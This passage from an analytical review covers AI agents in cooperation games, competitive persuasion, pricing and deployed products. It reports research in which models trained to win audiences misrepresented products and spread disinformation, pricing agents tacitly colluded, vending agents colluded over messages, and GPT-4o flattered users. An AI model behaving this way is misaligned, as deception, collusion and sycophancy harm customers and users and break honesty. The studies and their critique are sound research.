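Rehm's design separates the effects of the game from those of the players better than the original design did. In the smallest lake, the rules caused most of the failures. The plentiful lake had enough for every agent to survive, yet agents without laws still failed almost half the time. Laws seemed to help there, but the improvement was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. Many of the models were small, so these results don't show how the best models of 2026 would perform.

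Groups in the smallest lake could save themselves by expelling a member, but agents often proposed this and then voted it down. Rehm varied when one such law would take effect. When the ballot named an agent for immediate removal, 8% of votes were in favour. When the removal would happen only in a later crisis, so that the ballot showed nobody being removed, support rose to 55%. This looks like the political habit of accepting a sacrifice as long as it comes later and falls on nobody in particular. But the agents could also have had a moral objection to expelling a named member, and human voters might have the same one.

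Waiting to remove a member appeared to raise the risk of starvation. All seven groups that removed a member in the first three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that first did so in the seventh round or later. Rehm warns that the numbers are small and that the groups able to act early may have been healthier to begin with.

Success in the smallest lake rose to 27.5% when the models reasoned at length before deciding, and separately when the group began with 100 units in a shared treasury. With longer reasoning, every success involved removing a member. With the treasury, which changed the agents' circumstances but not the models, ten of the eleven successes kept all five agents. Wording also mattered, and adding a single sentence could raise the share of agents voting for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. An agent's willingness to make sacrifices for its group is therefore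 not a fixed trait acquired from its training text.

### Reasoning models and public goods

While the fishery tests whether agents can restrain themselves, a public goods game tests whether they will contribute to something that benefits everyone. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each in every one of 15 rounds. They multiplied the agents' contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally within the group. If all seven are in one group, each token contributed returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to its contributor, so an agent always earns more in that round by keeping it. But if everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

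The agents could also join a group that let members reward or fine each other. The researchers based the game on a 2006 experiment and compared the agents' results with those of the people in it.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 tokens |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 |
| People | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 |
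| o1-preview | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 |

The models at the bottom of the table are reasoning models. In the fishery, agents failed because they didn't foresee what would happen. Here the failing agents seem to have calculated their own interest correctly and acted on it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the agents no goal in the prompt, so the instructions didn't cause the failure, and the human result shows that players can cooperate in this game.

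The self-interest must therefore have come from the models, but the experiment can't show how they acquired it. They might have learned from economics textbooks that a rational player contributes nothing, or training on task rewards might have taught them to maximize whatever number they are given. The model o3-mini contributed more at high effort than at low effort, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the self-interest. Fines probably explain why the high-effort agents still earned only about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or fined anyone.

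Other experiments have found models to be more generous than people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with people over 100 rounds of a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Most of the models cooperated more than the people. But people cooperated more when they kept the same opponent, who could reciprocate later, whereas the models cooperated slightly less. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites a study in which models' contributions to a public good could stay the same even when it returned nothing.

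An agent that gives the same amount whatever it gets back isn't weighing the future against the present. Its cooperation looks farsighted only when the game rewards cooperation. Changing the payoff is an easy way to check whether an agent responds to consequences at all, and any test of cooperation should probably include it.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win competitions for an audience. These competitions differ from a commons, where everybody loses when the resource runs out. The title alludes to Scott Alexander's essay about competitions in which everyone sacrifices something they value to keep up.

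Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for real political candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people who read two versions of each text and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

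Each trained model competed against its untrained original, so a 50% success rate would mean no improvement. GPT-4o checked the messages for misconduct. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Type of misconduct | Messages with misconduct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% |
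| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |

Misconduct rose in five of these six cases. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it raised the number of people killed in a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media also increased. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

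El and Zou call this a race to the bottom, and the sales figures illustrate how it would work. If two shops use the same Llama model and split their customers equally, either can raise its share to 55.9% by training its model. The other can then win its customers back by training its own, which restores the equal split but leaves both shops making more misleading pitches. Each shop has a reason to train its model whatever the other does, though neither is ahead once both have done so. Most of the harm falls on the public, as with other externalities that companies neglect.

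El and Zou's experiment covers only the first step of this race, since they trained each model against an opponent that didn't respond. Work described in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* provides evidence for the later steps. When prompts competed and those that did best individually survived, the agents using them ended up refusing to cooperate, but agents stayed cooperative when the researchers selected whole groups by their results. The outcome therefore depended on the rule for choosing winners, as the comparison with institutions would predict.

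The harm in *Moloch's Bargain* is easy to overstate. Its abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% in one row of its results. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. El and Zou checked for disinformation only by testing whether a message contained numbers that weren't in the source. When they repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and education instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but election disinformation did not rise on average and harmful encouragement fell slightly.

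The prompts don't easily explain the deception, because they asked the models to stay faithful to the facts as well as win over the audience, while the training rewarded only winning over the audience. The audience chose between finished messages, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognise and punish a false claim. As in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, the problem may be that the judges lacked information.

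El and Zou didn't train a control model in the same way on randomly chosen messages, which would have isolated the effect of competition. Retraining a model can weaken its earlier safety training whatever the new material is, so part of the rise might have happened without competition. The experiment also can't show whether the models learned to exaggerate from human advertising. GPT-4o-mini did the judging, and the sales pitches it chose may not be the ones that the people who wrote its training text would have chosen.

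### Running a business for a year

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, has a model run a simulated vending machine over a long period. Each task is simple, but earlier decisions affect later ones. They found that the agents' performance often deteriorated over a long run. A poor result on this test is weak evidence that the model undervalues the future, because even a patient agent is likely to do badly if it can no longer keep track of its business.

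The company Andon Labs has since extended the test. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and its Arena version has several agents running competing machines, according to *AutoVend* (2026), which sets agents a similar task at a larger scale. *AutoVend* also notes that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Even a full year's profit is a proxy, because an agent can raise it by choosing better stock or by cheating its customers.

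In an experiment that Andon Labs published in 2026, competing AI agents could message each other and used the messages to collude. The experiment leaves open whether agents need to communicate, or even to be dishonest, to keep prices high.

### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent could see both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. It couldn't contact the other agent and wasn't told its competitor was a computer program. The researchers told each agent to maximize long-run profit and did not suggest that it cooperate.

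The study's formula for customer demand gives each firm's profit at different prices. Suppose each unit costs $1 to make. If each firm charges whatever earns it the most that period, given the other's price, both end up charging about $1.47 and earning about $22. If both charge $1.93, which is what a single owner of the two firms would choose, each earns about $34. A firm that cuts its price to $1.65 while its rival stays at $1.93 earns about $41 in that period.

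If the rival responds by returning to $1.47 permanently, the firm that cut its price gains $7 once and loses about $11 in every later period. The cut is profitable only if the firm values the next period's profit at less than about 40% of this period's, so high prices depend on patient firms. In this market, a shortsighted pricing agent would be better for customers, and the main concern is that agents neglect outsiders.

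Fish and colleagues tested two sets of instructions, one repeating that the agent should focus on profit and the other mentioning that a lower price usually means more sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both, but the first set produced higher prices, with profits close to those of a monopoly. The agents given the first set already knew that cutting prices increases sales, because they said so when asked. Wording that looks harmless can therefore make collusion worse.

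To find out why, the researchers went back to earlier points in the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices than it originally had, by about 5% of the extra margin a monopoly would charge. Notes about undercutting the rival lowered prices by a similar amount. The agents' pricing was also consistent with rewarding a competitor's high prices and punishing its low ones. The main result held when the firms faced different levels of demand, when the researchers told the agents to discount the future, and when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4.

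### Whether collusion needs human text

Pricing is the only case here that includes a comparison with programs not trained on human data. In earlier work, Calvano and colleagues had put much simpler programs in the same market. These used Q-learning, which starts with no knowledge of markets and learns by trial and error which prices are most profitable. They too ended up charging more than the competitive price and punishing price cuts. Pursuing profit in a repeated game can therefore produce cartel-like behaviour without any human data, given enough time, so the same behaviour in a language model is not by itself evidence of inheritance.

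Human text may still explain why the language models reached high prices so quickly. The Q-learning programs needed a long and costly training period, whereas GPT-4 set high prices soon after the start, presumably because it had already learned about price wars from its training text. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with strong cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high and those with weaker skills favoured undercutting. If models resemble managers in this respect, more capable ones may be more likely to collude.

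*Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model firms chose how much of several goods to produce and divided the markets between them without exchanging messages. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain the general concern that competent agents can each serve their own users well and still produce a bad result for everybody. Neither better models nor training data free of human greed would remove this problem.

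Fish and colleagues say it is still unclear what in a model's training makes it avoid price wars, because nobody can yet reliably trace such a tendency to particular documents. They also say that court cases and academic papers about price-fixing, including their own, could make later models more likely to fix prices. Researchers could test this with Tice and colleagues' method, by adding documents about cartels to one model's training text. If that model priced no higher than one trained without them, the documents would not be the cause.

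## Evidence from deployed systems

Unlike the pricing simulations, deployed systems affect real patients, readers and users, sometimes hundreds of millions of them. At that scale, a flaw too small to notice in a laboratory can do a lot of harm. But researchers can't rerun a hospital's year or a product launch with one thing changed, so they usually have to work backwards from what happened, often using records that only the company holds.

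### Medical costs as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs. They can't offer it to everyone, so they buy software that scores patients by risk, and they help those with the highest scores. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. According to the insurer SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, the software covered 70 million patients a year.

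The health systems wanted to find people who were going to get sick, but the software predicted each patient's future medical costs, as similar products across the industry did. Cost was a natural choice because insurance records contain it for every patient and sick people generally cost more to treat. The program predicted costs accurately, but health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because the two groups had unequal access to care.

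Suppose two patients each need $10,000 worth of care. One receives all of it, and the other, who has trouble getting appointments, receives 70%. A perfect prediction of costs gives the first patient a score of $10,000 and the second a score of $7,000. The second patient would have to need about $14,300 worth of care to score $10,000. Patients with poor access are therefore sicker than other patients with the same score, even though every prediction is correct.

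Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software only predicted costs, and a high prediction brought a patient more help. *Turning Lemons into Reflux*, part of a collection of AI failures from the American nonprofit research organisation MITRE, describes the system's goal as driving down costs. But a generous hospital that used the same score would have made the same mistake.

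Obermeyer and colleagues also tested a remedy with the manufacturer. When the program predicted a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone, the racial gap in illness among patients with the same score shrank by 84%. The test used the manufacturer's data, so it doesn't show what hospitals went on to use. But it comes close to meeting the strict test of inheritance, because changing little besides what the program learned to predict removed most of the flaw.

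Whether the software amplified the gap is less clear. It passed on an existing inequality in spending, but to tell whether it made things worse, researchers would need to know whom doctors would have picked without it. The measure of illness is also imperfect, since people who seldom see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses. If Black patients saw doctors less often, the true gap was larger than the measured one. The software wasn't shortsighted in the strict sense, because it was built to predict the future, but it is better evidence for the broader claim that a system trained on an institution's records can take on the institution's failures.

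### Twitter's ranking and what its users wanted

Social media companies usually rank posts by expected engagement, or how likely a user is to like, share or reply to each one. In theory, this can serve impulses that users would rather resist. Milli and colleagues tested whether this happened on Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For several hundred users, they collected the first ten posts in Twitter's ranked feed and the ten that would have come first in a chronological feed. The users then answered questions about posts from both feeds, including whether they wanted to see posts like these. The study could therefore compare the two feeds for the same person, which is rare in studies of deployed systems.

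Among political posts, 62% of those the ranking chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility toward the other political side appeared in 46% of the ranked posts and 38% of the chronological ones. Users said the ranked posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking picked for them. People wrote the angry posts, and the ranking amplified them by increasing their share of what other people saw.

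The same audit also found that, across posts of all kinds, users slightly preferred the ones the ranking chose. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what users wanted except in politics, where it was a poor one. Milli and colleagues also reranked the posts by what users said they wanted, which reduced angry and partisan content but may have reinforced echo chambers. As outsiders, they could rerank only the posts they had collected and could not change Twitter's feed itself.

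The chronological feed favours accounts that post often, so it is not a neutral baseline either. The audit counted how much more or less often each account appeared in the ranked feeds than in the chronological ones. Reuters lost the most, appearing 518 fewer times, followed by the *New York Times* with 394 fewer, and most of the other accounts that lost heavily were also news organisations. They publish around the clock, so their posts take up much of a feed that shows the newest posts first. Some of the gain for other accounts probably came from the ranked feeds showing fewer of these posts. The accounts that gained most included partisan commentators from both sides, but also several that post curiosities and funny videos.

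Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, gained 1,236, more than eight times as much as the next account. The counts can't show whether his posts attracted that much engagement or whether the company had adjusted the ranking in his favour. If it had, the feed was optimizing for more than engagement.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment that moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 American election campaign. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and their political polarization did not change significantly. So a feed can hold people's attention, and make them angrier about a particular post, without measurably changing their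 politics over three months. Neither study tests MITRE's claim that YouTube's recommendations push people toward increasingly extreme content because it keeps them watching.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o caused ChatGPT to flatter its users, as models had done in experiments with simulated users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI withdrew the update and then published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

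OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to how the company used feedback. OpenAI had wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective, but wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" without fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more detailed and names several possible causes. OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of users, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding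 sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

Besides complimenting people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI didn't publish how much more often it did this than the old version, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, including tests of mathematics, coding, personality and safety, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which compared the new version with the old one among a small number of users, and those users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The company later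 called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's A/B test had a comparison group, which observational studies usually lack, but its results still misled the company. OpenAI judged the new version partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same signal it had just added to the training. A test scored this way will tend to favour any flattery that training on the ratings has produced. The expert testers could judge the model independently of the ratings, but they had no figures to weigh against the favourable test results.

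This part of the failure was institutional. People at OpenAI had a measurement and a vague misgiving, and they trusted the measurement, much as the executives in the earnings survey prioritised the quarterly figure. The company's choice affected the model's behaviour whether or not the model had inherited the same habit from human writing.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, so the company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. Afterwards it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to block releases over behaviour problems even when the A/B results looked good, and to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback.

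OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish separate tests of each, so readers can't tell from its accounts how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The company had some evidence that memory made sycophancy worse in certain cases, but not that it did so generally. The quick withdrawal also depended on people being able to recognise the flattery as they read the answers, which they couldn't do with bad advice about the distant future.

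### Conversations that weaken a user's judgment

In the Anthropic study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways an assistant could weaken someone's judgment: confirming false beliefs, making moral judgments for them, and taking over decisions that ought to express their own values. In one pattern, the model wrote message after message for a user to send to a romantic interest, with instructions about how many hours to wait before sending the next.

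A transcript seldom reveals what a person really values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for harm. For example, they rated the potential for false beliefs as mild if the model left a mistaken statistic uncorrected and severe if it confirmed a delusion. In conversations rated moderate or severe, they also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret. The table combines their figures with those in Anthropic's summary of the study.

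| What the assistant might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Severe cases were rare, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

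In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for harm were more likely than average to get a thumbs up. This was true of all three kinds of harm. The pattern also held across subjects, so it didn't arise simply because people rate conversations about their relationships more generously.

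Ratings fell below average when the transcript contained signs that a user had taken an action, or accepted a value judgment, that wasn't really their own. Some of these users had sent a message Claude had drafted and then written that they regretted it instantly. Nobody in the study rated the same advice twice, so the ratings don't show that people approve of such advice at first and change their minds later. The low ratings came from different conversations, which the researchers had identified partly by users' expressions of regret, so they were almost bound to be lower.

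Users who had adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, still rated their conversations above average. Most expressed no regret, although the consequences included lost money and damaged relationships. In the shopping experiment with hindsight ratings, participants changed their minds because the researchers told them how their purchase had turned out. Someone who falsely believes that their relatives are spying on them may never receive that kind of correction, so their rating a year later could be as favourable as the first.

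Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would reinforce the problem. They wrote 360 prompts that were especially likely to draw out disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then chose the best answer. The share of chosen answers that were disempowering changed little when there were more answers to choose from. So the reward model favoured such answers less than raw user ratings would, but it didn't discourage them either. The program that judged whether answers were disempowering was inconsistent, which may have hidden a small effect in either direction.

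Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. That was shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase was spread over several months, so the new models probably don't explain all of it. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. People may also complain less about simple mistakes as models make fewer of them, which would make other kinds of conversation a larger share of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

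The absolute rates are uncertain because the classifier is imperfect. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale two people choosing levels at random would come that close 62.5% of the time. Small errors matter a great deal when counting rare cases. A rate of 1 in 1,300 means about 1,140 severe cases of potential false belief among the 1.5 million conversations. If the classifier had wrongly labelled just 1 ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, 750 of those cases would be mistakes. The rates could also be too low, because the initial screening missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who regret following a piece of advice don't always return to tell the chatbot.

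The written descriptions of these conversations may also make them sound worse than they were. Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that the tool it uses to summarize groups of conversations sometimes assumes the worst, partly because its instructions slightly favour descriptions that make harmful behaviour clear. The study used an earlier version of this tool. The warning applies more to the study's vivid summaries than to its rates, since the classifier could answer "none".

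The main alternative to blaming the model is that users wanted its verdicts. Anthropic points out that users asked "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?" and got answers, rather than being passively manipulated. People also ask friends, relatives and fortune-tellers for verdicts, and the study has no figures on how often those advisers confirm a mistaken suspicion, so it can't show that Claude is worse than they are, or worse than no adviser at all. When it published the study, Anthropic was proposing safeguards that would track patterns across a user's conversations, because its existing ones mostly looked at single exchanges. It also proposed teaching people to notice when they are handing over a judgment.

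### Who can check the companies' evidence

Anthropic made the product, owned the data and classified the conversations. The machine learning conference ICML accepted *Who's in Charge?*, so reviewers assessed its methods, but they couldn't examine the conversations. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo reports a wider complaint from researchers that AI companies release only the usage data they want others to see. Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Guo that no independent source could corroborate that data. Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real conversations with AI.

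Public collections of conversations avoid the problem of company control but have their own gaps. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) used conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to contribute. It classified 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message to see how often users checked or challenged what they were told. The study therefore excludes answers that users acted on without replying, and these users may be the ones most influenced by the advice.

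In 2026 Anthropic also tried letting outside researchers ask their own questions about its data. Anthropic (2026) describes three studies, by groups at Stanford and Oxford and by METR, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Claude answered the questions for each conversation, and the researchers received only totals and summaries. Anthropic could review the researchers' reports for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse the model, but it couldn't otherwise control what they published.

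The arrangement is an improvement, but Anthropic still had a good deal of influence. It chose three groups it already knew and paid for the analysis. It also removed or edited the summaries covering about 3% to 4% of the conversations, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards. Since nobody could read the underlying conversations, poorly worded questions were hard to detect. Anthropic dropped one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading results.

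*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) describes the Stanford group's data, which came from 249,834 conversations over two weeks. According to Anthropic, the group found that more than half of the conversations involved delegating consequential work (work that affects other people or is hard to undo). In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted, and people usually adapted its output instead of using it word for word. This suggests that people rarely give up their judgment entirely, which fits the low rates in Sharma and colleagues' study. The Stanford group's findings don't show that the work turned out well, and the outcomes of decisions that are hard to undo may not be apparent for years.

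To find out whether an assistant's advice is shortsighted, researchers would need to know what happened to its users months or years later. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, and Anthropic keeps most conversations for only a limited time. Each outside study drew a new random sample, which helps protect users' identities but prevents anyone from following a user over time. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the flaw in the health-care software because medical records link each patient's score to their later health.

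## Training toward considered preferences

Better records of what happens to users would show developers which advice turned out badly, but they would still have to decide what a model should aim at. Most research is vague about this. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

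Several proposals aim at something better than the choices people actually make. Each needs somebody to decide what counts as better.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would respect his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. He proposes that a very powerful AI should serve the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind, which he defines as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster," were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act on people's extrapolated wishes where they agree.

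The definition corrects for motives people reject in themselves as well as for ignorance. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, so Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. The same reasoning could exclude the walker's stop at the doughnut shop, if the walker wishes to be someone who resists temptation. Accusing people of short-termism already involves comparing them with a slightly extrapolated version of themselves.

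To find out what people would want if they knew more and reflected more, an AI would need a procedure that extrapolates their wishes from a model of their minds. Yudkowsky doesn't supply one. He thought that writing it as an ordinary program would be hopeless and that developers would have to teach the task to a generally intelligent AI. He also named three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy: spread, muddle and distance. Spread is unpredictability. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today.

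Questions about the far future are likely to score poorly on these measures. Most residents of a town would agree to replace its water pipes once they saw a reliable forecast of the damage, so their considered preference is a short step from their current one. It is harder to decide how much they should give up for people born in 300 years, and sensible people might reach different answers however long they thought about it.

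As precautions, Yudkowsky would require more agreement for the AI to steer humanity toward a particular future than for it to prevent something, and would have it stop if people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate. He also admitted that some of the remaining problems "may be impossible or ill-defined."

Part of the difficulty is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Yudkowsky's AI could examine Fred's brain as well as his behaviour, but it would still need a normative assumption to treat the hatred as the flaw and the moral belief as the real Fred.

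*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist curious about a mathematical game. They want different things partly because they know different things, so teaching someone a great deal may replace their goals as well as correct their mistakes. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) criticises the assumption that a hypothetical, idealised state reflects human values more accurately than the messy preferences people express.

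Under this proposal, humanity in principle decides which preferences are better. But Yudkowsky accepts that programmers would choose the starting procedure, and that a different choice might lead to different results. He wanted the procedure to be able to replace itself if it went against people's extrapolated wishes, which would limit but not remove the programmers' influence.

No experiment tests the full proposal, but a modest version suits today's assistants. Yudkowsky thought a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. An assistant following this rule would tell Fred where the diamond is and then accept his decision. Yudkowsky considered the rule too weak for an extremely powerful AI, because such an AI could warn Fred about a disastrous wish and then grant it.

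### A floor beneath people's preferences

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) make a proposal that developers could start on now, based on the gap between what people reward in the moment and what they say they want. People may value their wellbeing but still watch videos until late at night, and institutions profit from such lapses and help sustain them.

They make the same argument about whole societies. People living under corrupt institutions often have good reason to use bribes and personal connections, but doing so keeps the institutions corrupt. A model that helped everyone follow local practice would make reform harder. They cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans said bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because people can believe this and hate it. A better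 example is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable.

Their solution is a floor of four requirements, each of which developers can check against something other than approval:

- Competence means solving the user's actual problem. Developers would judge a business plan by a measure chosen in advance, such as whether the business survives.
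- Factual accuracy depends on how well the model's claims and forecasts match events.
- Honesty requires that the model's stated confidence match its own internal probabilities, and that it not leave things out to win approval.
- Lawfulness means not helping people to undermine rules that apply predictably to everyone, for example by fabricating evidence or arranging bribes.

Competence is the objective, and the other three are constraints that the model may not break to get a better result. If no answer satisfies them all, the model should refuse. Within these constraints, Kazeev and Phan want models to adapt to local conventions about language and dates, and to present the range of reasonable views on real disagreements about values, such as economic growth versus conservation.

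Kazeev and Phan make honesty a constraint because rewarding outcomes alone would teach a model to deceive people for their own good. Suppose a treatment cures half of the patients who complete it. If a model reports this honestly, 60 patients in 100 complete the treatment and 30 recover. If it claims that the treatment nearly always works, 80 complete it and 40 recover. A reward based only on recoveries favours the lie. They call this the paternalism loophole and describe it as the mirror image of sycophancy, in which a model deceives people to win their approval. Their model could choose what to emphasise, as a tactful doctor does, but it couldn't invent a cure rate.

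One objection is that the floor is undemocratic because it overrides what majorities prefer. Kazeev and Phan reply that a fair procedure can still produce bad norms, and that majorities have often supported discrimination. They add that training on ratings isn't democratic either, since it reflects whichever raters a company paid for. This is a good reply to defenders of the present system, but it doesn't give their own floor a mandate. They want developers to publish the floor with reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They also say no new institution is necessary, because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. That would leave the decisions mostly to the experts who write the tests.

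Another objection is that accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness are themselves the values of one culture. Kazeev and Phan concede that their defence comes from a particular tradition, but argue that each requirement can be judged against something other than popular opinion. This argument is strongest for accuracy, because a forecast of rain is right or wrong in every culture. It is weaker for competence, because someone has to choose which outcome to measure. A course of study might raise a student's earnings but reduce their independence. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines which outcome to measure, and that choosing between contested goals belongs above the floor.

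Lawfulness is harder still, because laws can conflict with honesty. Kazeev and Phan would let a model obey a law that requires it to omit information, such as the European right to have search results removed, provided it disclosed the omission where it could. If a government requires a model to assert something false, they think the developer must either obey or leave the market.

The commercial objection is that users will abandon an honest assistant for a flattering one. Kazeev and Phan answer that AI companies already treat sycophancy as a defect once they find it, and that the harm done by flattering models may eventually change what customers and regulators demand. OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o update supports the first point, though the flattery there was obvious, while the second point is a hope. Kazeev and Phan also accept that users will discard an assistant that lectures them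 for requesting a sales pitch, so their model would write a persuasive pitch but refuse to invent a customer's testimonial. How strictly developers enforce the floor therefore depends partly on what users will accept, which weakens the claim that it is non-negotiable.

Kazeev and Phan's paper makes an argument but doesn't report training a model this way. The nearest evidence is Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, in which ratings informed by the outcome produced better advice than immediate ratings. Many outcomes arrive too late to train on. For those, Kazeev and Phan recommend proxies that correlate with the outcome, which again raises the problem of Goodhart's law.

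The floor also includes no discount rate. If a town asks for a budget that balances this year, a competent model will produce one. The honesty requirement should make it mention that the old pipes may burst, but the town can ignore the warning. Such a model would expose shortsighted choices without preventing them. If the town considered the warning and still wanted to put off the repairs, its choice wouldn't be short-termist in the strict sense.

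### Consistency and consent

Developers could instead train models to follow general rules, or axioms, of rational choice. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recommends this over copying people's choices, and argues that some axioms are widely accepted. One is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A system that assumes this can infer the preference for A over C from the other two without asking.

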